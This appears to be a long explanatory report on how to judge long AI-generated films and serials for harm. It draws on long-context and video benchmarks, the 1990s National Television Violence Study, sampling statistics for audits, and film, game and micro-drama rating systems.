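The commercial models did worst where the evidence was most spread out. Their combined accuracy was 59.8% on pairs that could be settled with one or two sentences, and 41.6% on pairs that required the whole book. Irrelevant text could also lower accuracy. Karpinska and colleagues asked about individual stories in four collections, giving the models either the one story or the entire collection. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the entire collection, while the scores of Google's Gemini models stayed fairly stable. The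 models also did worse on fantasy and science fiction than on historical novels, perhaps because general knowledge about the world was less useful there.

GPT-4o sometimes gave a wrong reason for a correct verdict. Three of the researchers checked its explanations for 69 claims that it had labelled correctly, and found 15 of the explanations wrong. That is a serious error rate for a moderator who wants to know which chapters to reread.

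GPT-4o was also tested with search. A keyword program picked the 50 excerpts that best matched each claim, on average 17% of the book, and GPT-4o judged the claim from those. On the pairs that all the commercial models could process, it scored 51.0% with search and 58.2% with the full book. With search, it scored 73.3% on pairs that depended on a sentence or two, although there were only about 15 of these, and 41.4% on pairs that depended on the whole book. The appeal of search is its lower price. All the search runs together cost $330, while running six commercial models on full books cost about $8,000.

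Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *SagaScale* with newer models and longer books. They had a model write questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, using encyclopedia articles about the books. They then discarded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book, along with those that failed other checks, which left 1,124. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% of these correctly with the whole novel in its context window, 60.6% when it could search up to eight times, and 50.1% with a single search that returned three short passages.

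Unusually, Gemini's accuracy stayed level even for books of more than half a million tokens. GPT-4.1 mini, which also has a context window of a million tokens, did no better with the whole text (49.6%) than with repeated searches (50.1%). Models with smaller windows scored zero on any book that didn't fit.

*SagaScale* has no human baseline. Du and colleagues checked 100 of the questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, which suggests a perfect reader would score around 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and later models may well have closed much of the gap. A larger limitation is that Du and colleagues wanted questions with objective answers they could verify, such as what happens to Mara's hands. A model could answer these very well and still be bad at interpretation, such as judging whether the book blames the vaccine.

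### How well models follow a film

*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest equivalent of NoCha for films. Annotators watched 53 old, freely licensed films, which averaged 88 minutes, and wrote 868 pairs of true and false claims about events that a viewer would remember. People who had watched a film once and answered from memory got 84.1% of the pairs right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, got 63.8%, and GPT-4o got 49.8%. The comparison slightly favours people because they could hear the soundtrack, while the models had only frames and subtitles.

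Most of Gemini's score came from the dialogue, as it got 58.9% from the subtitles alone and 37.9% from the frames alone. This helps evaluators, because a whole film's subtitles take up little space and record the dialogue without gaps. But the subtitles would show little of a message told in pictures, such as Jonas taking his daughter fishing.

Some of the score came from what Gemini had memorized about the films. It still got 45.4% of the pairs right when given only a film's title and year, even though the researchers had looked for films with few online reviews. A model can't have memorized a newly generated film, so it might do worse on one.

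With only a Wikipedia synopsis, Gemini scored 27.9%, barely better than guessing. The claims were about central events, so the score is a warning about what summaries leave out. But it isn't a fair measure of chunk-and-merge, where an evaluator can ask for longer summaries and specify what to keep. Gemini may also have marked true claims false because the synopsis didn't mention them, and one wrong answer fails the whole pair.

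Zaranis and colleagues also tested how much a perfect search would help. For about one pair in eight, annotators had marked the part of the film needed to judge the claims. Gemini got 59.4% of these pairs right with subtitles and frames from the whole film, and 74.0% when the frames came only from the marked part. So the model could often interpret the right scene when given it. Its weak point was finding the scene, which would be even harder without a claim to guide the search.

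Other researchers have tested newer models on hospital footage. *MedHorizon* (2026) contains questions about complete medical procedures, in which the relevant moments are rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41.1% correctly. *HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026) includes a similar test with later models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 56.7% on whole procedures and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.0%, compared with 27.8% for a text-only baseline. The two tests use different questions, so the difference in scores doesn't measure progress. None of the ten models in *HeiCo-FOCUS* was satisfactory at locating events in time, and a reviewer needs to know when a flagged event occurs in a two-hour film.

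General video is hard for models too. *Video-MME-v2* scores related questions in groups, so that a model can't do well on scattered correct answers. Human experts scored 90.7 on this measure, 41.3 points above the models. *Perception Test 2025* (2026) includes 59 questions about walking-tour videos that last an hour or more, on which people scored 99.6%. Two competing teams used a form of chunk-and-merge, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro described short segments and then reasoned over the descriptions. The organisers call the year's improvement impressive, but with so few questions, a single answer moves the score by 1.7 points.

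All these tests ask the model a specific question. A safety evaluator has only a general one, whether anything is wrong with the film. Even on short videos, models rarely flagged compositional harm unprompted. A good evaluator would therefore need to score well on questions about a film, but a high score would not be enough to show that a model is a good evaluator.

### Planting a defect

A more direct way to test an evaluator is to plant a known defect in a long video and see whether the evaluator notices. Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) did this for quality defects in *SLVMEval*, a paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR. They started with videos made by people, 19 minutes long on average and up to 2 hours 54 minutes, each with a written description of every clip. They damaged some of the clips in one of ten ways and asked evaluators whether the original or the damaged version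 was better, aEither-or choice that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

The strongest evaluator was OpenAI's GPT-5 in the role of judge model. It couldn't take in every frame, so it received one still from the middle of each clip. These are six of the ten defects:

| Planted defect | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated backgrounds | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 90.1% | 96.5% |
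| Objects in the wrong colours | 84.3% | 96.8% |
| Five clips removed | 51.3% | 84.7% |
| Five clips moved elsewhere | 50.3% | 86.6% |
| Moving clips frozen | 35.3% | 95.9% |

GPT-5 did well on damage that shows in a single picture and was at chance when clips were missing or out of place. The frozen clips were a poor test of the model, because Matsuda and colleagues froze each clip on its middle frame and then gave GPT-5 middle frames. It had almost no evidence of motion in either version. (That would predict a score near 50%, and it doesn't explain 35.3%.)

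That excuse doesn't apply to the moved clips, because the stills were in the wrong order and the written description gave the right one. An evaluator that misses this mismatch may also struggle to tell a film about a man's slide into extremism from the same scenes in reverse, although a complete reversal is a much bigger change. Even when the videos were first converted to text, a method similar to chunk-and-merge, GPT-5 scored only 43.5% on the moved clips.

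The human scores also need careful interpretation. Matsuda and colleagues kept only pairs in which the damage was clear to crowd workers, which removed about two fifths of the candidates. When clips were missing, a worker might also have noticed that one video was shorter. That clue wasn't available when clips were moved, though, and people got 86.6% of those right.

Workers who rate long videos tend to skip through them, so *SLVMEval* locked the answer buttons until a worker had moved the playhead to the damaged stretch and confirmed having checked it. The paper's supplement describes this lock only for the step where workers verified the damage, not for the comparison that produced the human scores. The researchers also checked for suspiciously fast work and for answers that disagreed with everyone else's, and excluded 227 workers.

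Even the careful workers can't have watched everything. The payments come to about 108 yen per pair of videos. The researchers wanted to pay more than Japan's average minimum wage, so they must have expected each pair to take no more than about six minutes, but two average videos run for 38 minutes. Watching only part of the videos is sensible when the damage is at a known place.

### Good stories and safe ones

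All ten defects in *SLVMEval* concern quality, as do two prominent benchmarks of long generated video. *NarrLV* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much story a video generator can convey. Its prompts contain one to six narrative units, each a stretch in which the scene, objects and action stay the same. A language model turns each prompt into questions, such as whether the scene and main objects appear and whether each change takes place. A multimodal model then answers each question five times from the video, and the score is the share of favourable answers.

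*DirectorBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 40 checks on script, picture, sound, how these fit together, and technical stability. Several AI agents run the checks and skip any that don't apply, such as checks on lip movements in a landscape film. Transitions between shots were the weak point, averaging only 0.256 out of 1 across four video-making systems, compared with 0.71 for giving users what they had asked for. The videos mostly run for minutes, not hours.

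Neither benchmark checks for harm, so a harmful film could score well on both. If a user orders a film of Mara and Jonas, a version that leaves out the nurse conveys less of the prompt and scores lower than a faithful version that includes the anti-vaccine message. Cumulative messaging is a kind of consistency, so an evaluator that rewards consistency may even score a series higher if it repeats the same message throughout.

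The method could still be useful for safety. *NarrLV* derives its questions from the prompt, so none of them cover a message that the prompt doesn't mention. An evaluator could instead derive them from a written policy and ask, for every film, who gets hurt, what the film presents as the cause, and whether anything later corrects that impression. An evaluator who asked the last question would have known to look for chapter 22.

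### Planting a message

Researchers could test whether an evaluator detects cumulative messaging by planting a lesson in a story instead of a defect. Leng and colleagues made matched hateful and harmless versions of picture stories, but the stories had at most five panels. A longer test could use the hypothetical eighty-episode children's serial in which telling a parent always backfires.

The harmless version needs the same children and the same eighty problems, but telling a parent should help in forty episodes and backfire in the other forty. The forty episodes where it backfires can be identical in both versions. No single episode would then show that a series is harmful, because a child in a harmless series sometimes gets bad advice too. The researchers would need to confirm this with viewers who see separate episodes in random order, much as Wang and colleagues did with video segments.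 They should also generate both versions in the same way. If they edited only one, an evaluator could pass by spotting the edits.

It would help to add versions between the balanced series and the fully slanted one, in which telling a parent backfires in fifty, sixty or seventy episodes. An evaluator that reacts only at eighty episodes is of little use, because few real series would be so uniform. If it reacts at forty-five, it would flag many harmless series.

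*SLVMEval* gives the evaluator a specific aspect to judge and an undamaged copy for comparison, but a platform has neither. Testers should therefore show the evaluator one version at a time and ask first what the series teaches, and only then whether it discourages children from asking for help. A model that succeeds only with the direct question could still check for lessons that someone has already listed.

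The human baseline would be the most time-consuming part. A lesson spread over eighty episodes has no single damaged stretch that a playhead lock could send people to, so they would have to watch the whole series. At ten minutes an episode, that is more than 13 hours each. Seeing one version would affect how a person judged the other, so each version needs its own viewers. With thirty people per version, testing only the two extremes of the scale would take 800 hours of viewing in total.

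## The National Television Violence Study and auditing by sample

In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to know how television portrayed violence. The 23 channels they chose broadcast about 143,000 hours a year between 6 am and 11 pm, too much to watch in full. They therefore carried out a sampling audit, which means judging a random selection to estimate the rate of a problem in the whole. Every year for three years, they organised about three times as much viewing as the 800 hours for the imaginary serial.

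The National Television Violence Study covered 1994 to 1997, when Congress was debating how to protect children from violent programmes. The cable industry's trade association paid for it, and researchers at four universities did the work. In the largest part, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara analysed entertainment programmes and judged violence at three levels, from the single act to the whole programme. That makes their analysis a useful model for auditing long generated works.

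### A week assembled from many weeks

Earlier researchers often recorded one intact week of television. *Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001) explains that George Gerbner's team did this from 1967 to 1985. The method is convenient, but an anniversary or a big sporting event can make the week unusual. Some samples were even smaller. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on a bill, *Children's Protection from Violent Programming Act* (1997), cites a 41% rise in television violence between 1992 and 1994, based on monitoring ten channels on a single day in each of those years. With only two days of data, researchers can't tell a trend from one unusually violent evening.

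The National Television Violence Study used a composite week, a Monday-to-Sunday schedule made up of programmes from randomly chosen dates across many weeks. *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (edited by Seawell, 1997) reports that in the first year the researchers spread the sampling over 20 weeks and examined 2,693 programmes, about 2,500 hours. The third year's sample ran from October 1996 to June 1997. Hwang, who reanalysed the data for a master's thesis, gives its size as 3,212 programmes and 2,586 hours. A complete week on 23 channels, at 17 hours a day, would be 2,737 hours, so the sample filled about 94% of the schedule.

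The published totals don't all match. Education Week's *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (1998) gives 2,750 programmes for the third year, perhaps because the researchers sampled some programmes they didn't analyse. The FCC's *Violent Television Programming And Its Impact on Children* (2004), a notice from the US broadcasting regulator, gives more than 10,000 hours over the three years, but the yearly figures add up to only about 7,100. The regulator may have confused hours with programmes, of which there were roughly 10,000.

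### The act, the scene and the whole story

The researchers counted a portrayal as violent if it showed a credible threat of physical force, the use of force intended to harm a living being, or injuries from off-screen violence. The smallest unit was the violent interaction, in which one perpetrator commits one type of act against one target. If a robber punches a guard, shoots him and then shoots a customer, there are three interactions, because the act changes and then the target changes. For each interaction, the coders (the people who watched and classified the programmes) recorded details such as the weapon, the motive and the pain shown. They also compared the injury on screen with what the act would cause in real life.

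The next unit was the scene, a run of related violence without a significant break. Here the coders noted rewards, punishments, humour and blood. Only after watching the whole programme did they record whether the violence caused lasting suffering, how the story punished it overall, and whether the programme had an anti-violence theme. A programme had such a theme if it met any one of four criteria:

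- It presented or discussed alternatives to violence.
- Its main characters repeatedly discussed the bad consequences of violence.
- It emphasised the physical pain and emotional suffering that violence caused.
- Punishments clearly and consistently outweighed rewards throughout the plot.

Suppose the robber's friends cheer him after the robbery. Half an hour later in the programme, the guard has lost his job and can't sleep, and at the end the robber tells his son from prison that he ruined two families. At the scene level, the coders would correctly record a reward and no punishment. At the programme level, they would record long-term suffering and an anti-violence theme, which they could not have found in the robbery scene alone, however carefully they judged it.

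*Media Violence*, an appendix to the US Surgeon General's 2001 report on youth violence, reproduces results from all three levels. The figure for anti-violence themes comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's report.

| Level | What the coders found |
|---|---|
| Violent interactions | 58% showed no pain, 47% showed no harm and 40% showed harm unrealistically |
| Violent scenes | 86% showed no blood or gore |
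| Violent programmes | 16% showed long-term consequences and about 4% had a strong anti-violence theme |

About 60% of programmes contained some violence. The violence looks mild in individual scenes, and a classifier trained to find gore would pass most of it. That mildness looks worse over a whole programme, because the stories so rarely show what violence does to people. Clip-level tools are badly suited to finding this omission, because almost every clip of a violent film lacks long-term consequences, even when the film ends by showing them.

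The 84% of violent programmes that showed no long-term consequences also form a kind of cumulative message. One comedy in which a man shrugs off a blow to the head teaches very little, but thousands of such programmes may suggest that blows to the head don't matter. The researchers could detect this pattern by counting because they had used earlier research on viewers to decide which features to count. They would not have noticed a lesson that their codebook didn't cover.

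The coders also judged nothing larger than a single programme. If a serial showed an assault in one episode and the victim's long recovery in the next four, they would have judged each sampled episode separately. The children's serial in which telling a parent always backfires would have appeared in the data as a few unrelated stories.

### How far the coders agreed

The coders in the third year were 56 undergraduates, each with about 40 hours of classroom training and 20 hours of laboratory practice. If only one student watched each programme, each student watched an average of 46 hours of television, not counting pausing or rewinding.

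The researchers tested agreement by having coders judge the same programmes, 20 in total. In the median test, 68% of coders came within 20% of the most common count of interactions, and 78% did so for scenes. The totals are therefore rough, and the published ones vary widely. The Senate Commerce Committee reports over 18,000 violent incidents in the second year's sample, and Hwang gives 16,000 interactions for the third. Kunkel (2007), one of the study's leaders, gives an average of 6,000 a week in *The Effects of Television Violence on Children*. His figure can't be right for the third year, because Hwang analysed 11,931 interactions from that year even after leaving out every perpetrator who was neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

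Coders agreed more closely on what the violence was like. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median score was 0.91 for whether an act seemed justified, 0.75 for lasting harm across the programme, 0.70 for pain and 1.0 for the anti-violence theme. The last score is less impressive than it looks because the theme is rare. If 4% of violent programmes have it, the chance that a test set of 20 contains none is 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44, and coders who always answer "no" would then agree perfectly. An audit of something rare should include known examples in its agreement test to check whether coders can recognise it.

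The detailed codes remained useful after the study ended. The original researchers had reported purely good characters together with those who were both good and bad, but their coders had recorded the two types separately, so Hwang could separate them without rewatching anything. She found that stories presented 64% of violence by purely good characters as justified, compared with 5% of violence by bad ones.

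### A dispute over the trend

The broadcast networks had paid for a rival study at UCLA, whose researchers examined every network series instead of a sample of one or two weeks. Education Week reported in 1998 that the UCLA study had found a steady decline in violent network programmes. A spokesman for the broadcasters said that the vast majority of television violence was on pay cable. According to the FCC, however, the cable-funded study found that the share of prime-time broadcast network programmes that contained violence rose from 53% to 67% during its three years.

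UCLA's definition of violence included unintended harm, and the other study's did not. Sample size matters too. A sample of 2,750 independent programmes, 60% of them violent, has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But four networks with three hours of prime time a night fill only 84 hours of a composite week. If those hours held 100 programmes, the margin for each year was nearly ten points, so chance could account for much of the rise. Kunkel testified that the results varied by no more than "a percent or two" from year to year, which is plausible for television as a whole but not for prime time.

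The broadcasters also objected that violent crime was falling, which they said the study's theory couldn't explain. This objection concerns television's effects on viewers, which the Santa Barbara team did not measure. The team relied on other people's experiments to conclude that most television violence probably encourages aggression.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that an auditor draws 300 ten-second clips at random from a large library of AI-made films, watches them all in 50 minutes, and finds no violations. The rate in the library could still be above zero. To find a reasonable upper limit, the auditor can look for the rate p at which a completely clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

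(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099.

The 95% upper limit is therefore just under 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n when n independent samples contain no violations. The size of the library hardly matters, provided that it is much larger than the sample. The same 50 minutes of viewing would give this limit for ten thousand films or ten million, so sampling suits a medium that machines can produce faster than people can watch.

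A limit of 1% still allows an average of seven violations per two-hour film. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clips, or more than eight hours of viewing, and even that rate could put a violation in every second film. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If a judge model reviews the clips and catches only half of the violations, the upper limit doubles to about 2%.

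Sampling can estimate how often something happens, but it is a poor way to find a particular event. The 1,300 hours of *Nothing, Forever* amount to 468,000 ten-second clips. If the offensive routine filled three of them, a random sample of 300 clips would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any of it.

### Ten clips from the same film

It is easier to obtain 30 films and take ten clips from each than to obtain 300 films. The auditor still watches 300 clips but learns less, because clips from the same film tend to resemble one another. The within-film correlation measures how much. At 0, two clips from one film are no more alike than clips from different films, and at 1 all the clips in a film share the same verdict. With m clips per film and a correlation of ρ, the loss of information is given by the design effect:

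design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For ten clips and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 clips carry as much information as 300 / 5.5 ≈ 55 independent ones. If none contains a violation, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5.5% instead of 1%.

Sampling more clips from the same films adds little information. With 20 clips from each of 30 films, the design effect is 10.5, so the 600 clips give about as much information as 57 independent ones. With this correlation, 30 films can never give more information than 60 independent clips, however many clips the auditor takes. One clip from each of 300 films would take half as much viewing as those 600 clips and give more than five times the information.

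The television data have the same structure. The 16,000 interactions in the third year came from fewer than 2,000 violent programmes, averaging at least eight per programme. All the interactions in a programme share its ending, so their correlation for lasting consequences is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of programmes. Including several episodes of one daily cartoon may reduce it further. Hwang's statistical tests treated the interactions as independent, which makes small differences look too certain. She guarded against this partly by disregarding differences of less than five percentage points.

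### Three scenes that matter only together

For isolated violations, then, an auditor should spread the clips over as many films as possible. For compositional harm this is close to the worst possible plan. Suppose that a film's harmful meaning depends on three particular segments, like the chapters about Mara, the nurse and Jonas's daughter. If the auditor samples a tenth of the segments independently, the chance of drawing all three is

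0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in a thousand audits. Sampling half of the film raises the chance only to one in eight. To have an even chance of drawing all three, the auditor would need to watch about 79% of the film and might as well watch the rest.

Sampling whole works solves this problem without any extra viewing. Imagine a library of 1,000 films, 20 of which have a harmful meaning of this kind. An auditor who watches a tenth of every film will see all three segments in an average of 0.02 of those 20. An auditor who spends the same time watching 100 films from beginning to end can expect to see two of the harmful films in full, but may still fail to understand them.

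Contiguous blocks are a compromise. In a two-hour film, one randomly placed 12-minute block is again a tenth of the running time. It covers all three segments about 8% of the time if they fall within three minutes somewhere in the middle of the film, but never if they are an hour apart. Blocks are therefore suited to finding a misleading montage or a cruel joke with a long set-up, but they can't replace the complete work when its ending changes the meaning of its beginning.

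Reviewers also need context to avoid mistaking harmless works for harmful ones. Researchers at AUT, a university in New Zealand, found that trailers compress a programme's most violent incidents into about 30 seconds and leave out the story around them. On some channels, roughly five minutes of promotions per hour contained almost as much violent content as the 45 minutes of programmes. A reviewer who sees a random clip also has to judge any violence without its story, although the clip, unlike a trailer, wasn't selected for violence.

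Even complete episodes can be too small a unit. *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas* covers 33 dramas broadcast between 2000 and 2018. Researchers coded every other episode, about 1,476 hours without commercials. This is a sensible way to measure how often guns appear, but it always misses part of a story that runs over two consecutive episodes. The researchers also divided each episode into five-minute segments and recorded whether violence and guns appeared in each. Such records can show that a shooting took place, but not whether the victim's family was still grieving at the end.

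### Sampling what people watch

The National Television Violence Study chose its channels by popularity, but it gave an hour at dawn with a tiny audience the same weight as an hour of prime time. Its results therefore describe what the channels broadcast, and violence may have been more or less common in what people watched. The difference was limited for television, because 23 channels can show only 23 programmes at once. It could be larger for a video platform, which can have millions of items that almost nobody opens.

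A library of 10,000 AI-made children's videos might have 100 popular ones that receive 90% of the views. If 5% of the popular videos and 0.1% of the others are harmful, the library contains about 15 harmful videos, or 0.15% of the total. A random sample of 300 videos would contain none of them about 64% of the time. An auditor could instead sample 300 views at random and judge the video watched in each. If harmful videos are as popular as the others in their group, they account for 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.1% ≈ 4.5% of views, so the auditor would find 13 or 14 harmful views on average. Both samples are accurate, but sampling videos would help a company decide whether its generator is producing bad ones, while sampling views shows what children are watching.

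The gun-violence study took its dramas from the top 30 in the audience ratings, which is a rough way to sample by view. This method leaves out unpopular programmes, while a random draw of views gives them a small chance of being picked. Little-watched items may still need a separate sample, since a video with 50 viewers can seriously harm one of them.

Conversations and games generated for one person vary widely in length, so an auditor must also choose whether to sample by session or by minute. Suppose that 90 of 100 sessions last ten minutes and the other ten last five hours. Drawing sessions at random picks a long one 10% of the time. Drawing minutes at random, then reviewing the whole session around each, picks a long one 77% of the time. Sampling by minute is better for studying drift, which takes time to develop. To estimate the share of all sessions that go wrong, the auditor would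 then have to give the long ones less weight.

An auditor can combine these methods to check for the children's serial in which asking for help always backfires. The auditor draws random minutes of viewing from a platform's records, finds the series each minute belongs to, and watches that series from the first episode to the last. The 2,586 hours in the third year of the television study would cover 194 complete series of eighty ten-minute episodes. If none taught the lesson, the rule of three would put the upper limit on such series at about 1.5% of viewing time. The auditor would need fewer hours than this in practice, because a popular series may be drawn several times but needs watching only once.

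A judge model could screen every series first, and people could then watch the ones it flags. They would also have to watch a random sample of the series it passed, to check for harmful ones it missed. If the model passes 10,000 series and people find nothing wrong in a random sample of 300, as many as 100 harmful ones may remain.

Only the platform has the viewing records that this design needs. An outside auditor can weight series by their public view counts, but a view may last two hours or three seconds. The auditor could also open a test account for an invented child and record what the platform recommends. That sample would show only what that one account is offered, and the recommendations would depend on what the auditor clicked on first.

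## Film, game and serial-drama ratings

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) checks films by watching them. In 2025 it classified 1,315 feature films for British cinemas, the most in its 113-year history. If they averaged two hours, that is about 2,630 hours of viewing, close to one year's sample in the National Television Violence Study. BBFC staff watch each film in full rather than a sample, so the person rating it has seen all the scenes its meaning depends on, even if they are an hour apart.

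The board's examiners, called compliance officers, give each film an age rating, from U for everyone up to 18. Of the films submitted for cinemas in 2025, 45% were rated 15, 35% were rated 12A (which admits younger children with an adult) and 4% were rated 18.

The officers consider the context of each scene and the film's theme, tone and overall impact, rather than just counting scenes. In its guide to rating sexual violence, the BBFC explains that how a film treats a theme matters as well as the theme itself. *The Color Purple*, whose heroine survives years of abuse, received a 12A partly because of its overall tone. A program that listed the film's distressing scenes would have no obvious place to record the tone.

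The same shot can count for more in a trailer than in the film it came from. BBFC officers apply the same guidelines to trailers as to features, but they rate trailers a little more cautiously, according to *Rate a Trailer*, a BBFC teaching page for students. One reason is that cinema audiences don't choose the trailers they see. The other is that a trailer is too short for its story to justify borderline material.

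An age rating still covers only some of the ways a work can be harmful. A film about Mara and Jonas would have no gore or swearing, so it could get a low rating even from an officer who fully understood its message about vaccines. Officers, like the coders who studied television violence, need a category in which to record what they notice.

### Software that takes notes for the examiner

The BBFC first used a custom AI tool to help classify a streaming catalogue before HBO Max launched in Britain in March 2026. The tool marked violence, nudity, bad language and other issues for officers to review, and the officers decided every rating. The BBFC says the officers finished the entire catalogue in six months, and that it would otherwise have taken about 1,570 working days.

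A dozen officers working full time could get through 1,570 working days in about six months without any AI. The announcement doesn't give the number of days officers spent using the tool, so the saving is unknown. It also doesn't report how many issues the tool missed.

The BBFC is also developing a tool called Mira, with a government grant of nearly £1 million. Mira records the strength, severity and timing of each issue, and the BBFC argues that it can spot details a human eye would miss. That is plausible for a swear word in a noisy scene, but it is harder to assign a time and severity to tone. Officers lose nothing by consulting the notes while they watch the whole film, but if they watch only the marked moments, they are again judging clips.

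Streaming services now do much of the rating themselves. Netflix has rated its British catalogue to the BBFC's standards for more than five years, and Prime Video moved to a similar arrangement in July 2025 after a 12-month pilot. The BBFC trains Prime Video's staff and audits their decisions. In BBFC research, 96% of parents considered the ratings on Netflix helpful, which suggests that parents trust the ratings but doesn't measure how often the ratings are right.

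### Games that nobody plays to the end

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the games industry founded in 1994, rates games in North America without first playing them through. Many games take 50 hours or more to play, according to ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so three raters would need at least 150 hours in total to play one of these games. Even then, they could miss content that depends on a player's choices, such as what happens if the player spares a character the raters killed.

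The ESRB instead relies on the publisher to disclose a game's content. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling, context, what the game rewards and how much control the player has. The publisher then supplies a video of typical play and the most extreme content. It must also disclose relevant material that is on the disc but that players can't normally reach. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. ESRB staff check the recommendation, sometimes against ratings for similar games, and the publisher can accept the result or change the game and start again.

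The video has to show the most extreme moments in context. ESRB staff member Rocco Buffalino said in an interview published by the ESRB that raters don't want "a decapitation montage" and need to know why the decapitations happen. This context gives them a better chance of detecting compositional harm than isolated stills would. The video is less useful for detecting cumulative messages, because a lesson built up over forty hours of play, such as that asking for help always backfires, has no most extreme moment for the publisher to film.

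A publisher might also leave content out of its submission, so the ESRB tests many games after release and follows public comments. It can fine the publisher of a boxed game up to $1 million for incomplete disclosure. Downloadable additions usually keep the rating of the original game, but the publisher must submit any with content that exceeds that rating. If players have to install such an addition, the ESRB can change the rating of the whole game.

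Games sold only online go through a faster rating process. The developer answers a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of rating bodies, and software assigns ratings for different regions. The ESRB can then test the game and correct the rating wherever a digital store displays it. Checking after release is practical because changing a label on a web page is much easier than recalling boxed copies.

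Examiners at NICAM in the Netherlands and the Games Rating Authority in Britain play games for PEGI, the rating system used in most of Europe, but they can't play them all. Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026) records that PEGI once issued around 1,500 licences a year and now issues that many a day. At one hour per game, PEGI would need almost 190 examiners working eight-hour days. Mobile stores carry several hundred thousand games, and platforms where users make the games carry several million, according to a PEGI briefing (2026).

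### Rating what a game does to a player's evening

A game can also be unsuitable because of how it makes people play. In June 2026, PEGI began rating newly submitted games on features that affect spending, contact with strangers and the pressure to return. The ratings below come from the slides and meeting notes.

| Feature | PEGI age rating |
|---|---|
| Rewards for coming back each day | 7 |
| Loss of content or status for staying away | 12 |
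| Paid subscriptions or offers with a countdown | 12 |
| Paid items with a random result | 16 |
| Communication with no blocking, reporting or moderation | 18 |

Examiners can evaluate a whole work this way without seeing all of it. A player who loses a hard-won title after missing a day may feel pressure for months, but an examiner can find the rule that causes it in minutes. The same rule applies to every player, however differently they play.

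PEGI also planned to start reclassifying some existing games in October 2026. According to Better Internet for Kids, PEGI saw little point in re-rating an old football game that a new edition would soon replace, and more reason to revisit online games that keep changing. PEGI can easily find games with paid random items because it has records of them, but it has no records of which older games pressure players to return, so someone would have to check the games for this.

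### Micro-dramas and the price of a review

Film boards have time to watch films because films have been slow and expensive to make. Micro-dramas, which are serials for phones, are much cheaper to make and often have dozens of episodes of a minute or two each. China has built a review system for them under its broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration.

Under rules that took effect in June 2024, a platform could carry a micro-drama only after someone had reviewed and registered it. Who reviewed it depended mainly on the budget. For series that cost at least 1 million yuan, or that a platform meant to promote heavily, producers had to register a plan before filming and submit the finished series to the broadcasting authorities. Provincial authorities handled series that cost between 300,000 and 1 million yuan. Platforms reviewed cheaper series themselves.

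Allocating reviewers by budget is reasonable when expensive series are also the most watched. AI weakens that link because a producer who needs no actors, sets or camera crew can make a series for far less. Under these thresholds, the platform that profits from such a series would often be its only reviewer. Regulators can move the thresholds, but cost will remain a poor guide to harm or audience size. The rule partly addresses this by moving a cheap series into the top group if a platform promotes it heavily.

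Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated video. The labels show that a series was made with AI, but a reviewer still has to watch it to judge whether it is fit for children.

A series of eighty 90-second episodes runs for two hours, the same as a film. A reviewer who watches for six hours a day can finish three. If producers released 1,000 such series a day, the platforms would need more than 330 reviewers to watch each one once. They would be tempted to split each series among several reviewers, who could then all miss a lesson spread across its episodes.

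### Whose standards, and at what cost to speech

People who have seen the same complete work can still disagree about how to rate it. PEGI now gives a 16 to any game with paid random items, such as card packs in a football game. The ESRB declined to do the same. According to Wccftech's *The ESRB Won’t Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes*, it told The Game Business that the change could confuse parents, and it prefers a separate notice next to the age rating. The same football game can therefore be rated suitable for young children in Ohio but carry a 16 in Denmark.

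Academics told PEGI that they had no hard evidence that the card packs harm children, according to Better Internet for Kids, so neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to the packs' effects. PEGI's decision to rate them 16 is a defensible precaution based on a value judgment.

Software can handle some of these differences. CLEARD, a tool the BBFC (2025) began to pilot in May 2025, uses notes from one expert viewing to produce ratings for several countries. It should work well where countries agree on what to record but set different limits. If a country's ratings depend on something the expert didn't note, somebody has to watch again.

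How far a rating restricts expression depends on its consequences. PEGI's officials insist that a high rating is information for parents and not a punishment. In PEGI's survey of 5,114 European parents of children who play games, about 80% knew the labels, and half of those said they always followed them. Adults can also still play games rated 18. The Chinese system is much more restrictive, since a series can't lawfully be shown without approval, and a reviewer who can reject a story for its overall message can reject one that criticises the government.

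Voluntary rating systems can also pressure creators to change their work. The ESRB has no legal power to make anyone submit a game, but console makers won't carry an unrated game, so a publisher may cut a scene to get a lower rating. For a big studio, that is an ordinary business decision, but someone who makes AI films alone may not be able to afford a long review, and may leave out anything ambiguous to avoid one. Developers can also avoid PEGI ratings by selling on Steam, the large PC games store, which doesn't require them. The meeting notes record a worry that developers are moving there because it has fewer rules.

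### A character with no script

A board can still rate an AI-made film like *Steelay*. Once the makers have finished the edit, every audience sees the same 90 minutes, and an examiner can judge them like any other film. Rating becomes difficult when a game gives each player different words.

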